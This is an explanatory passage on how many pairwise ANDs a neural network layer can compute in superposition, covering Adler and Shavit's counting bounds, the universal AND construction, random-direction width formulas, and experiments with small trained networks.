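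For example, three features have three pairwise ANDs, which a layer can output in six orders. A layer that only has to produce one fixed order needs no adjustable bits, but a layer that we can set to produce any of the six needs at least three, since two bits have only four settings.

### A million ANDs in any order

For the general case, Adler and Shavit fix m′ pairs of features and consider all m′! orders in which a network could output their ANDs. The number of bits must be at least log₂(m′!), which is about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44) and grows like m′ log m′. A million ANDs therefore need at least about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 per AND. The bound holds even for inputs with two active features.

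Turning bits into neurons takes some assumptions about the network. Adler and Shavit assume a constant number of d × d weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight. With c matrices and b bits per weight, the network has cbd² bits, so

cbd² ≥ log₂(m′!)

and the width must be at least Ω(√(m′ log m′)). With two matrices and 16-bit weights, a million ANDs need at least 760 neurons. We can also fix the width and solve for the number of ANDs. Once m′ is larger than d, log m′ is larger than log d, so m′ can be at most O(d²/log d). For a width of 10,000, again with two matrices and 16-bit weights, the limit is about 126 million ANDs. Adler and Shavit's own construction reaches only about 300,000 at this width if we set its constants to one, although the two formulas differ only by a logarithmic factor.

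The assumption about bits per weight matters most. Adler and Shavit mention memorisation results in which a network stores Q arbitrary examples with only about √Q weights. Each weight then has to be very precise, and the total is still about Q bits. With unlimited precision, a layer of d threshold gates reading d bits would have a capacity of about d³ bits by Baldi and Vershynin's formula, and the counting argument would allow about d³/log d ANDs.

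The other two assumptions are less of a problem. An MLP with four times as many neurons as input dimensions has two matrices of 4d² weights each, which changes only the constant. A network with L layers has L times as many bits, but if each layer computes its own unrelated list of ANDs, those bits have to encode all L lists, so the average per layer stays at O(d²/log d).

Storage has no comparable limit, since the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. The stored features can use the same directions for every task, so the directions use none of the bits that specify the task. According to Adler and Shavit, no earlier result ruled out a layer computing exponentially many features too.

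### Networks that make mistakes

Real networks get some inputs wrong. If the mistakes are random and each output is right more than half the time, Bob can run the network repeatedly and take the most common answer, so the bound doesn't change. Permanent mistakes on particular inputs are harder to deal with. If all the functions in a family agree everywhere except on one input, a single fixed network with no adjustable bits can compute any of them with at most one input wrong.

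Adler and Shavit therefore look for a large group of functions that differ from one another on many inputs. If the network may be wrong on a share ε of the inputs, any two functions in the group must differ on more than a share 2ε. With 100 inputs and up to 10 mistakes, any two functions must differ on at least 21 inputs. The outputs Bob sees then differ from the right function on at most 10 inputs and from every other function in the group on at least 11, so he can find the right function by picking the closest one. Error-correcting codes work the same way, with each function as a codeword, its output on each input as a symbol, and the network's mistakes as corrupted symbols.

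If the task involves only a small fraction of all pairs, a network that always outputs zeros is right on nearly every input with two active features, because all the ANDs are 0. Adler and Shavit avoid this problem by testing the network on only m′ inputs, one for each pair in the task, with just that pair active. The correct output then has a single 1, in the position assigned to that pair.

They build the group by picking any order of the ANDs, discarding all orders too similar to it, picking another from those that remain, and so on. The resulting group has at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders, so the number of bits is still Ω(m′ log m′) for any fixed ε below 1/2.

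For this task, a more direct count gives a stronger bound. One setting of the weights can serve only those orders that agree with its outputs on a share 1 − ε of the test inputs. There are at most m′!/((1 − ε)m′)! such orders, so covering all m′! of them takes at least ((1 − ε)m′)! settings. The table compares the two bounds for a million ANDs:

| Test inputs the network may get wrong | Bits, by Adler and Shavit's proof | Bits, by the direct count |
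|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 million | 18.5 million |
| 10% | 14.5 million | 16.5 million |
| 25% | 8.7 million | 13.6 million |
| 50% | No bound | 8.7 million |
| 90% | No bound | 1.5 million |

Even a network that fails on most test inputs needs many bits, because there are so many possible orders that guessing rarely helps.

### Outputs in any order

So far the bound has come entirely from the order of the outputs. That order matters if a fixed later stage needs each AND in a particular position, but the layers of a trained network are trained together. Swapping two outputs of a layer, along with the corresponding weights in the next layer, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Adler and Shavit list the assumption of ordered outputs as a limitation, and they prove a weaker bound for networks that only have to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order.

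The number of bits now depends on how many sets there are to choose from. With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a network without errors needs at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose m′ of them. For about a million ANDs, counting the choice of pairs in both columns, this gives:

| Input features | Bits if the order matters | Bits if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,415 (the task includes all pairs) | 18.5 million | 0 |
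| 2,001 (half of all pairs) | 20.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 1,000,000 (one pair in 500,000) | 38.9 million | 20.4 million |

When the task includes only a small fraction of all pairs, ignoring the order removes only about half the bits, so the limit of O(d²/log d) still holds. When it includes half of all pairs, each AND takes only about two bits to specify, and the limit rises to O(d²). When it includes every pair, there is only one possible set, so the argument gives no bound.

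Allowing permanent mistakes weakens the unordered bound further. Adler and Shavit's proof allows errors on fewer than one in eight of the test inputs and requires that the task include at most half of all pairs. The bound is then about 0.18 bits per AND, or 180,000 bits for a million ANDs.

### Why the universal AND doesn't break the limit

The universal AND of Hänni and colleagues seems to far exceed the ordered bound. As calculated earlier, 5,000 neurons can make all 500 billion pairwise ANDs of a million features readable when at most two features are active. The layer's weights are all 0 or 1, so they take up 5 billion bits. But specifying one order of the 500 billion ANDs takes about 19 trillion bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. The conflict looks real if the bound applies to the universal AND, and *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks trained on this task, describes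 the bounds as covering such circuits.

Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier version of this construction beats their lower bound. They point out that its inputs and outputs aren't in superposition, whereas theirs are. But this difference can't explain the result, because their proof makes no assumption about superposition, and they note that the bound holds whether or not the inputs or outputs are in superposition. Shi and colleagues rule out another possible explanation, that the universal AND gives only approximate answers. If a readout's error is always less than 1/2, a cutoff at 1/2 makes it exact.

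The key distinction, as Shi and colleagues explain, is between one fixed task and a family of tasks. The universal AND's weights can be the same every time, so they belong to T and don't count as task-specific bits. The lower bound counts only the bits needed to deliver the ANDs to a fixed readout in the requested order.

In the universal AND, the readouts contain the missing 19 trillion bits. We read the AND of two features by averaging the neurons connected to both, so we have to know which two features we want. Putting 500 billion ANDs in an arbitrary order means writing down 500 billion pairs of features, and the missing bits are in that list.

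Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) introduced this task in *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. They don't expect a real network to contain a layer with all of these readouts. Later parts of the model would read only the ANDs they need, and the counting argument does apply to those parts. If the next layer has d neurons and a fixed number of bits per weight, we can set it to pick out at most O(d²/log d) arbitrarily chosen ANDs, however many are readable.

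Li and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which no layer computes the ANDs before the readout. They store the features in random directions and read each AND directly from the stored vector with its own threshold unit. For a million features with ten active, their formula gives a width of about 1,400 for all 500 billion ANDs to be right on most inputs. They count only the width of the stored vector, and including the readout units would bring the total to 500 billion, the same as the naive solution with one neuron per AND.

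Other researchers had already argued informally for a limit of around d². Hänni and colleagues call Õ(d²) the information-theoretic limit on the number of features a network can both store and compute with, but they don't prove it. Bushnaq and Mendel argue in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) that each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, so the number of bits in a network's weights limits how many operations it can perform. This is a good argument for unrelated operations, but it fails for operations that follow a common rule, since "take the AND of every pair" specifies 500 billion of them at once.

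### What this means for one trained model

The bound does not set a minimum number of parameters for any particular function, so a single trained layer could compute far more than d²/log d features if they follow a pattern.

We can still get a limit for a single model by asking how compressible its features are. Suppose a program can work out the complete list of ANDs a layer computes from the architecture, the weights and a fixed readout rule. Together, those three things describe the list. If the list has no description shorter than B bits, the weights must contain at least B bits, minus the fixed number needed to describe the architecture and the rule. The length of the shortest description is called Kolmogorov complexity, and Adler and Shavit use the same idea in their proofs. So the limit applies to a single layer if its ANDs are an arbitrary selection, with no pattern that would allow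 a shorter description.

It's hard to know whether this describes a real model. Some of what a language model learns is fairly arbitrary, such as which author wrote which book, while other parts follow general rules. No general method can prove that a long list has no shorter description, so researchers could show that a model's features are compressible but usually couldn't show that they aren't.

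Adler and Shavit's results support the claim that, for arbitrary lists of ANDs, the largest number a network can be set to compute grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. A trained network may compute far fewer, because the proof doesn't require it to use its weights efficiently. It may also compute more if the features follow a rule. The results are therefore narrower than the conclusion in the paper's final abstract, which is that we can estimate how many features a network computes from its parameter count.

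### Shuffled training text

Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the bound to language models, but they don't try to prove it. They consider the family of all functions an architecture could have learned from different training texts. A model trained on English and the same model trained on Mandarin would presumably compute very different functions. They then take a text of r words and shuffle the words at random. If training on any two sufficiently different shuffles produced models whose outputs differ on a large enough share of inputs, the architecture would need Ω(r log r) bits of weights.

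This count is too high because real texts repeat words, and swapping one "the" for another leaves the text unchanged. With a fixed vocabulary, the logarithm of the number of distinct shuffles grows only in proportion to r, at roughly 10 bits per word for English.

Even with this correction, the assumption can't hold for a model trained on enough text. Suppose a model has a trillion 16-bit weights and its training text has ten trillion words. The weights contain 16 trillion bits, but specifying one shuffle of the text takes about 100 trillion. There are far more shuffles than settings of the weights, so training must produce the same model from a huge number of different shuffles. For this model, the assumption could hold only if the text had at most about 1.6 trillion words.

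A proof for shorter texts would relate the size of a model to the amount of text it can absorb. To calculate the number of features, we would also need to know how many bits of the training text each feature accounts for.

### Limits on pruning and distillation

Engineers often shrink trained networks by pruning them (removing weights), quantising them (storing each weight in fewer bits), or distilling them (training a smaller network to imitate the larger one). Adler and Shavit argue that their bound limits all of these methods.

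In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Adler and Shavit applied the bound to "lottery tickets", small sub-networks of a large network that can match its performance when trained on their own. They concluded that any such sub-network needs Ω(m′ log m′) parameters, however large the original network was. This is too strong if we count only the weights that remain after pruning, because the naive solution computes each of the m′ ANDs with one neuron and two nonzero weights. A million ANDs therefore need only two million nonzero weights.

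The bound on bits still holds in that example, because the positions of the weights also carry information. With a million input features, it takes about 20 bits to specify which feature a weight connects to. Specifying the positions of two million weights therefore takes about 40 million bits, just above the 38.9 million that an arbitrary ordered list requires. Pruning a network to a few weights saves less than it seems to if we also have to store their positions.

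The final version of the abstract no longer mentions lottery tickets. It describes a limit on how far one can sparsify or distil a model "while preserving its expressibility", meaning the range of functions it could be set to compute. But people who compress a trained model usually want to keep only the function it has learned. Shi and colleagues therefore point out that the bound applies to pruning or distillation only if the model's task and the way we count its parameters meet the proof's assumptions.

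The counting argument rules out a compression method that works equally well on every model. If a family contains 2^18,500,000 functions, no method can encode them all exactly in 10 million bits, because there aren't enough strings of that length. A method could still compress one particular model to a fraction of its size, but trying it may be the only way to know whether it does.

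## How does the count depend on sparsity and on the errors allowed?

Most of the bounds on computing ANDs leave out constants and treat k, the number of active features, as fixed. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; also called *The Ball and the Box*) gives exact constants for one version of the problem, in which threshold gates read every pairwise AND from a single stored vector. By its formulas, a modest increase in k can eliminate the benefit of superposition. The required width also depends on which errors we accept.

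### Reading every AND from one vector

Each of the m features gets a random direction in d dimensions, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. On each input, k random features are active, and the stored vector is the sum of their directions. Each pair of features has a threshold gate whose weights are the sum of the two directions. Without interference, the gate's weighted sum would be close to the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so a cutoff of 1.5 would give the AND.

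The other active features add an error of typical size √(k/d) to the reading of each feature. The largest error is about λ₁ = √(2 ln k) times this size among the k active features and about λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)) times this size among the m − k inactive ones.

With a cutoff of 1.5, the gates most likely to fail are those with exactly one active feature, which fail if their two errors sum to more than 1/2. In the worst case, a gate has the largest error of each kind, so every gate is correct if √(k/d) × (λ₁ + λ₀) is below 1/2, or equivalently if d exceeds 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

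A higher cutoff works better, because the gates with two active features have room to spare. There are few of them, and their worst error is only about 2λ₁ times the typical size. With a cutoff of θ, the two conditions are:

- one active feature: √(k/d) × (λ₁ + λ₀) < θ − 1
- two active features: √(k/d) × 2λ₁ < 2 − θ

Adding them gives √(k/d) × (3λ₁ + λ₀) < 1, so d must exceed k(3λ₁ + λ₀)², and some cutoff then satisfies both.

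Li and colleagues prove that these thresholds are sharp. As k and m/k grow, a width above the threshold by any fixed percentage almost always works, and one below it by any fixed percentage almost always fails. For the better cutoff, the proof of failure covers only gates that share one rule for their weights and cutoff, so it's an open question whether tuning each gate separately would help.

### Two ways to count errors

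The formulas so far are for networks that get every output right with high probability. A stricter requirement is that the expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero. For example, if one input in a million produced a billion wrong outputs and the rest produced none, the network would almost always be perfect, but the expected number of wrong outputs would be 1,000.

Many gates can fail on the same input because they share a feature. When an active feature has an unusually large error, every gate that pairs it with an inactive feature moves closer to the cutoff. This hardly changes the chance that every gate is right, but it greatly increases the average number of errors.

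Each gate with one active feature can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the active feature's error and the inactive feature's error. The gate fails when the sum of these errors is too large. The expected count treats each gate separately, so it is the same as if the points were independent. Independent points would fill a disc (the ball) of radius √(λ₁² + λ₀²). The real points form a grid in a rectangle (the box) with half-sides λ₁ and λ₀, because many gates share the same error. For a million features with 50 active, the largest sum is about 8.42 on the disc and 8.05 at the corner of the rectangle.

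### Widths for a million features

Two requirements and two choices of cutoff give four thresholds. When ln k is negligible compared with ln m, the thresholds approach 16, 8, 4 and 2 times k ln m. The table compares these limits with the full formulas for m = 1,000,000 and k = 50. For these values, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs and the best cutoff is about 1.6.

| Requirement | Cutoff | Full formula | Width by full formula | Width by limit |
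|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors tend to zero | 1.5 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 14,182 | 11,052 |
| Every output right | 1.5 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 12,972 | 5,526 |
| Expected errors tend to zero | Best | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 9,821 | 2,763 |
| Every output right | Best | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 9,313 | 1,382 |

By the full formulas, the choice of requirement and cutoff changes the width by a factor of only about 1.5, whereas the limits give a factor of eight. The last limit is almost seven times too low. With 50 active features, it would come within 10% of the full formula only if the number of features had about 5,200 digits.

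The full formulas are also approximations, because the chance of success rises gradually with width. Li and colleagues give a more precise rule for that chance. Under this rule, a width of 9,313 gives about an 83% chance that every AND is right, and a 99% chance requires a width of about 14,200. The rule probably overstates the width needed, since its predicted success rate was never significantly higher than the rate in simulations, though those simulations had at least 64 active features, slightly more than in this example.

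These widths measure only the vector that the gates read, which has 9,313 entries instead of a million. There is still one gate for each AND. A later layer that needed all the results would also have to store them. With 50 active features, 1,225 ANDs are true on each input, and a similar formula gives a width of about 151,000 for storing all 500 billion results in random directions.

The widths in the table are specific to random directions, and a much narrower vector is possible if features can be stored in other ways. Suppose the features are numbered from 1 to m, and let p(y) be the product of (y − l)² over all active features l. If features 2 and 5 are active, then p(y) = (y − 2)²(y − 5)², which is 0 at 2 and 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number. So p(i) + p(j) is below 1/2 exactly when features i and j are both active. This sum is a weighted sum of the polynomial's 2k coefficients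 plus a constant, so one threshold gate can compute each AND from those coefficients. For k = 50, a vector of 100 numbers is enough. But with a million features, some of these numbers can be as large as 10⁶⁰⁰, which takes about 2,000 bits to store.

### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues simulated networks with up to 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about 1.1 trillion. They derived the exact joint distribution of the errors, so each simulated draw needed only the errors of the active features and the few most extreme errors among the inactive ones, and they didn't have to construct a trillion directions. The table shows results from 4,096 draws at each width, using a cutoff close to the best one. They calculated the expected errors directly from the distribution.

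| Width | Draws with every AND right | Expected number of wrong ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 164,032 | 0% | 2.5 million |
| 273,387 | 15% | 427 |
| 328,064 | 83% | 6.7 |
| 369,072 | 97% | 0.33 |
| 410,081 | 99.8% | 0.018 |

At a width of 369,072, the better cutoff gave entirely correct results in 3,984 draws, compared with two draws for a cutoff of 1.5.

A low average error on a task like this is poor evidence that a network computes all the ANDs correctly on any given input. At a width of 273,387, some AND was wrong in 85% of draws, yet the expected share of wrong ANDs was only 7 × 10⁻²². The share is so small because nearly all pairs have no active feature, and their gates are almost never wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong ANDs tends to zero whenever d grows faster than k, however many features there are.

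Testing on samples can also badly underestimate the expected number of errors. In an extreme case with 1,024⁶⁴ features, every AND was right in all 4,096 draws, but the expected number of wrong ANDs was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. No real network has that many features, but the trillion-feature network had a smaller version of the same problem. At a width of 369,072, the estimate from the sampled draws was 0.063 expected errors, about a fifth of the true value.

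### OR and majority

The same method covers any gate that outputs 1 when at least a certain number of its inputs are active. For a million features with 50 active, the widths that make every output right with the best cutoff are:

| Function | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| AND of two | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 9,313 |
| OR of two | k(λ₁ + 3λ₀)² | 17,236 |
| AND of three | k(5λ₁ + λ₀)² | 18,513 |
| Majority of three | k(3λ₁ + 3λ₀)² | 29,188 |

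OR needs more width than AND because its cutoff must separate pairs with one active feature from pairs with none. There are hundreds of billions of pairs with none, and both errors in such a pair can be extreme. In the limit of large m, an AND of any fixed number of features needs a width of 2k ln m, while the other two functions need nine times that width. In simulations with 1,024 active features, all four functions went from almost always failing to mostly succeeding near the widths the theory predicts.

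An extra layer would reduce these widths. Recovering each feature separately takes only k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or 3,243 dimensions in this example. A network could use a million gates to recover the features and then compute any of the four functions from their exact values.

### What more active features cost

To see the effect of sparsity, we can fix the width at 9,313 and use the formula for AND to find how many features the vector supports:

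| Active features | Features supported | Pairwise ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 10⁵⁹ |
| 40 | 95 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 50 | 1 million | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 60 | 1,900 | 1.8 million |

With 60 active features, random directions support fewer features than the vector has dimensions, so giving each feature its own dimension would be better. These numbers are rough because the formula is only approximate at this size, but they show why an estimate of a layer's capacity means little without an estimate of k. If we instead fix the number of features, the required width grows only slightly faster than k. For a million features, the required width reaches a million dimensions when about 3,300 of the features, or a third of one percent, are active.

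Features that these gates never read also increase the width needed. Suppose the same vector holds another set of features, also in random directions. If three quarters of the active features belong to that set, all the widths quadruple, and the example needs about 37,000 dimensions instead of 9,313.

All these figures are for random inputs, where much of the interference cancels. If the vector has to work for every set of k active features, Li and colleagues show that a cutoff of 1.5 needs a width proportional to k² log m, similar to the width needed for linear recovery of stored features. In the random-subset construction of Hänni and colleagues, the error bound implies that the width grows as k⁴.

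Adler and Shavit handle more than two active features by adding copies, which multiply the width of their layer by up to about k × 2ᵏ × log m, where k is the maximum number of active features and m is the number of input features. With constants set to one, a million ANDs take about 20,000 neurons when at most two features are active, 50 times fewer than the naive solution. With a million input features, the factor is about 480 for three active features, which more than cancels this reduction, and about 10¹⁸ for 50.

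The exponential growth in k may be avoidable. We get the same exponential factor if each copy includes each input with probability 1/2. A copy then contains a given active pair and none of the other k − 2 active features with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so each case needs about 2ᵏ copies, and the remaining factor of k log m comes from covering all the cases at once. If each copy included each input with probability 2/k, the probability of isolating the pair would be about 4/(e²k²), and the number of copies would grow only like k³ log m, provided the rest of the construction still worked. For k = 50 and a million features, that would still mean millions of copies.

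### No limit on active features

If any number of features can be active at once, computing m′ ANDs of separate pairs of features takes at least m′ neurons when each AND has its own cutoff readout. For example, the values of three such ANDs can occur in all 2³ = 8 combinations, but two neurons with these readouts can produce at most seven, for the same reason that three neurons reading two numbers have at most seven activation patterns.

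Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams. If a single layer could compute any list of m′ ANDs, with any number of features active, and its number of neurons grew more slowly than m′/log m′, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. For a million ANDs, m′/log m′ is about 50,000.

The conjecture is about two lists of N vectors, each with D entries that are 0 or 1. The problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to one in the second, meaning that the two have no 1 in the same position. For example, 1010 and 0101 are orthogonal, but 1010 and 0110 are not. Checking all pairs takes about N²D steps, and the conjecture is that no algorithm does much better unless the vectors are very short. *Online Orthogonal Vectors Revisited* (2026) states this formally: for any exponent below 2, there is a constant c such that no algorithm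 solves the problem for vectors with c log N entries in time N to that exponent. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) points out that faster algorithms exist when D is below log N.

Adler and Shavit don't give Williams's argument, but it may go roughly like this:

1. Take one vector from each list, and use the layer to compute the ANDs of their matching entries. The vectors are orthogonal exactly when all D results are 0.
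2. Each neuron's weighted sum splits into a part that depends only on the first vector and a part that depends only on the second.
3. If each sum has about log D bits and the number of neurons grows more slowly than D/log D, the sums can take relatively few combinations of values.
4. For each combination that makes every AND 0, store the first list's parts in a table, and look up the part that would complete each vector in the second list. This takes about N steps instead of N².
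5. When D = c log N, the number of combinations grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, so the total stays close to N steps.

The conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The best known algorithm's exponent approaches 2 as c grows. But the usual argument for the conjecture no longer holds, because Williams derived it from a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both that version and the original were refuted in October. The conjecture could still be true without them, and nobody knows how to turn the algorithms that refuted them into a fast one for orthogonal vectors.

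Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, then refuted a hypothesis that supported similar lower bounds for longer vectors. He credits the result almost entirely to AI. Chukhin, however, proves a version of the conjecture for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, showing that they need nearly N² gates if the vectors have enough entries. This is only weak support for the full conjecture, since these circuits can't even compute parity.

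A layer of the kind described in step 3 couldn't exist even if the conjecture were false. The ANDs of m′ separate pairs can produce 2^m′ different combinations of results, and the layer must have a different state for each one, which takes at least m′ bits. But if each neuron carries about log m′ bits and the number of neurons grows more slowly than m′/log m′, the layer has fewer than m′ bits once m′ is large enough.

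## Do trained networks compute this way?

The constructions for computing more ANDs than neurons use hand-chosen weights, and the proofs don't show that training would find them. Experiments on small networks show that training sometimes produces shared codes, depending on the task and the loss. There is much less evidence from language models, and it is hard to interpret because even a layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise AND readable.

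### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, a task they called compressed computation. The network received 100 features, most of them zero on any given input and the rest between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the correct output was x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix mapped the features to a vector of 1,000 entries. The MLP took this vector as input and added its result to it, and the matrix's transpose then mapped the sum to the 100 outputs.

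The vector already contains x, so the MLP seems to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs. A simple baseline assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50 features. The trained network had a lower squared error than this baseline, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 ReLUs. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution was less dependent on sparsity than computation in superposition should be, and partly for that reason they gave it a separate name.

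Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the random matrix. Its 100 directions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly, so each feature comes back with small amounts of the others mixed in. The MLP has to correct this as well, which makes its actual target

ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the list of all 100 features and M is a matrix whose entries are typically about 0.03 in size. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain MLP directly on this target and varied M. With a random M, the network beat the baseline in much the same way as before. The advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. Without M it disappeared. A network trained with M and then trained further without it immediately fell back to the baseline's error, so M wasn't just helping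 training find a good solution to the original task.

Without M, 50 neurons can't beat the baseline, at least when only one feature is active and it is positive. The network's 100 outputs for each of the 100 features form a 100 × 100 table. The correct table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. All the outputs come from the same 50 neurons, so the network's table has rank at most 50. Any table of that rank has a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly the baseline's error.

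With M, the correct table is stronger in some directions than in others, so the network can fit the 50 strongest directions and ignore the rest with less error. For a random symmetric M, a rough estimate based on this puts the largest advantage at entries of about 0.028, where the error is 24% below the baseline. This is consistent with the peak that Bhagat and colleagues observed. They also found that the neurons mostly read and write within the 50 strongest directions.

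The network's low error was therefore not evidence that it computed 100 ReLUs. Exactly how the network works is less clear. A solution that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone reproduced the overall pattern but not the full advantage. Shi and colleagues also point out that the published curves come from single training runs. But the main result has held up, since a later study also found no advantage when training on squared error without the mixing term.

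### Changing the loss produces a shared code

That later study is *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. They removed the connection that carries the input past the MLP, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each of the 100 features was active with a probability of 2%. A network trained on squared error learned half the features almost perfectly and the other half not at all. A network trained on the fourth power of the error learned all of them about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution as the fourth power.

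The exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 1 adds as much to the total squared error as 100 errors of 0.1 combined, but with fourth powers it adds 100 times as much as they do.

In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature has a strong positive weight, about 0.34, to between 5 and 7 neurons, and a weight of about −0.02 to the others. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. An active feature switches on its own set of neurons, and the output layer reads the feature from nearly the same set. Once Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim knew which neurons belonged to which feature, they could approximate the whole network with three numbers: the strong weight, the weak weight and a scale for the output. They also built networks from sets of neurons they had chosen themselves:

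| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained | 1 |
| Three numbers, with the trained network's sets | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, with evenly spread sets chosen to overlap little | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, with random sets of five neurons | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, a constant for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features exact, zero for the rest | about 28 |

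The particular sets hardly matter as long as they have little overlap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also describe concurrent work by Gibson, in which one-layer networks learned similar codes for the different task of identifying which inputs are active.

These experiments show that ordinary training can make one layer share its neurons among more functions than it has neurons. But the network computes only two functions per neuron, and only approximately. Shi and colleagues report that its output for an active feature averages about 0.81 times the correct value. The rank argument above then implies that its total squared error with one positive feature active is at least 38% higher than the baseline's. Whether the network beats the baseline depends on how we measure error, so Li and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming computation in superposition state exactly which guarantee they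 have established.

### Output channels in small networks

The networks above compute a separate function of each feature, but the theory is mostly about ANDs. In Adler and Shavit's construction, many ANDs have their own channel, a set of neurons that both of the AND's inputs write into. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for such channels in trained networks.

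Their first example is a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the correct output is 1 if both members of at least one pair are active. After the network was trained on 30,000 random inputs, the two members of each pair had almost identical weights into every neuron that pushed the output towards 1. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights into the same six neurons. Neurons that pushed the output towards 0 tended to have opposite weights for the two members, so they detected when one member was active without the other.

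The pattern was clear enough that Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the weights alone. They matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar in size across the neurons. When the network was trained on enough examples to learn the task well, this almost always found all the correct pairs.

This is good evidence for channels, but the network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have given each AND its own neuron and avoided interference. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces overlapping channels because many more solutions have overlapping channels than separate ones. Shared neurons therefore don't show that a network has run out of space.

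They then tested how many ANDs would fit. The new networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each AND had four inputs. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of neurons. A simple count explains this for 32 neurons and 32 ANDs:

1. About half the neurons, or 16, push the output towards 1.
2. About half of each neuron's 32 input weights are positive, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights.
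3. A channel neuron for an AND needs positive weights from all four of its inputs, so there is room for about 64 such matches, or two per AND.

The networks started to make errors when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per AND, and training didn't produce another method to replace the channels. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition. They add that networks can handle many more ANDs if each has only two inputs. The task is also easier than the one in the theory, because the network gives a single yes-or-no output and doesn't have to keep the ANDs separate for later layers.

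### A learned layer for every pair

Training can also lead to a very different solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on the universal AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of inputs readable. The standard network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. A linear readout, trained together with the layer, had to produce all 4,950 ANDs.

In the random-subset construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads only a small share of the inputs. In the trained network, every neuron read every input. The weights into a neuron took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs:

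| x₁ | x₂ | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for x₁ only | 0.1 for x₂ only | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last groups, subtract the two middle ones and multiply by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. Another active input adds noise to each neuron, but averaging over the many neurons in a group reduces this noise.

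Training produced this solution even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, the dense layer is more accurate than the random subsets when few inputs are active, because each readout averages over all the neurons rather than a small share. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation over many small weights. This network therefore has no small set of connections that carries out the computation, which is what researchers often look for.

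The readout has millions of trained weights, so the experiment limits the number of neurons but not the number of parameters. When ten or more inputs were active, some networks left the first layer close to its random starting weights and relied entirely on the readout. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values, and the readout still learned a similar pattern. The learned two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

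### Random layers make every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues prove that random weights are enough to compute pairwise ANDs. In their Theorem 3, a layer of ReLU neurons has no biases, and each weight into it is drawn independently from a normal distribution. If at most k features are active and the width is about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and treating k as fixed, then with high probability every pairwise AND has a linear readout with error below ε.

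To read the AND of features A and B, we compare the neurons where their two weights have the same sign with those where the signs differ. Suppose exactly two features are active and the weights have a standard deviation of 1. The average outputs are then:

| Active features | Neurons where A and B have the same sign | Neurons where they have opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
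| A and another | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Two others | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

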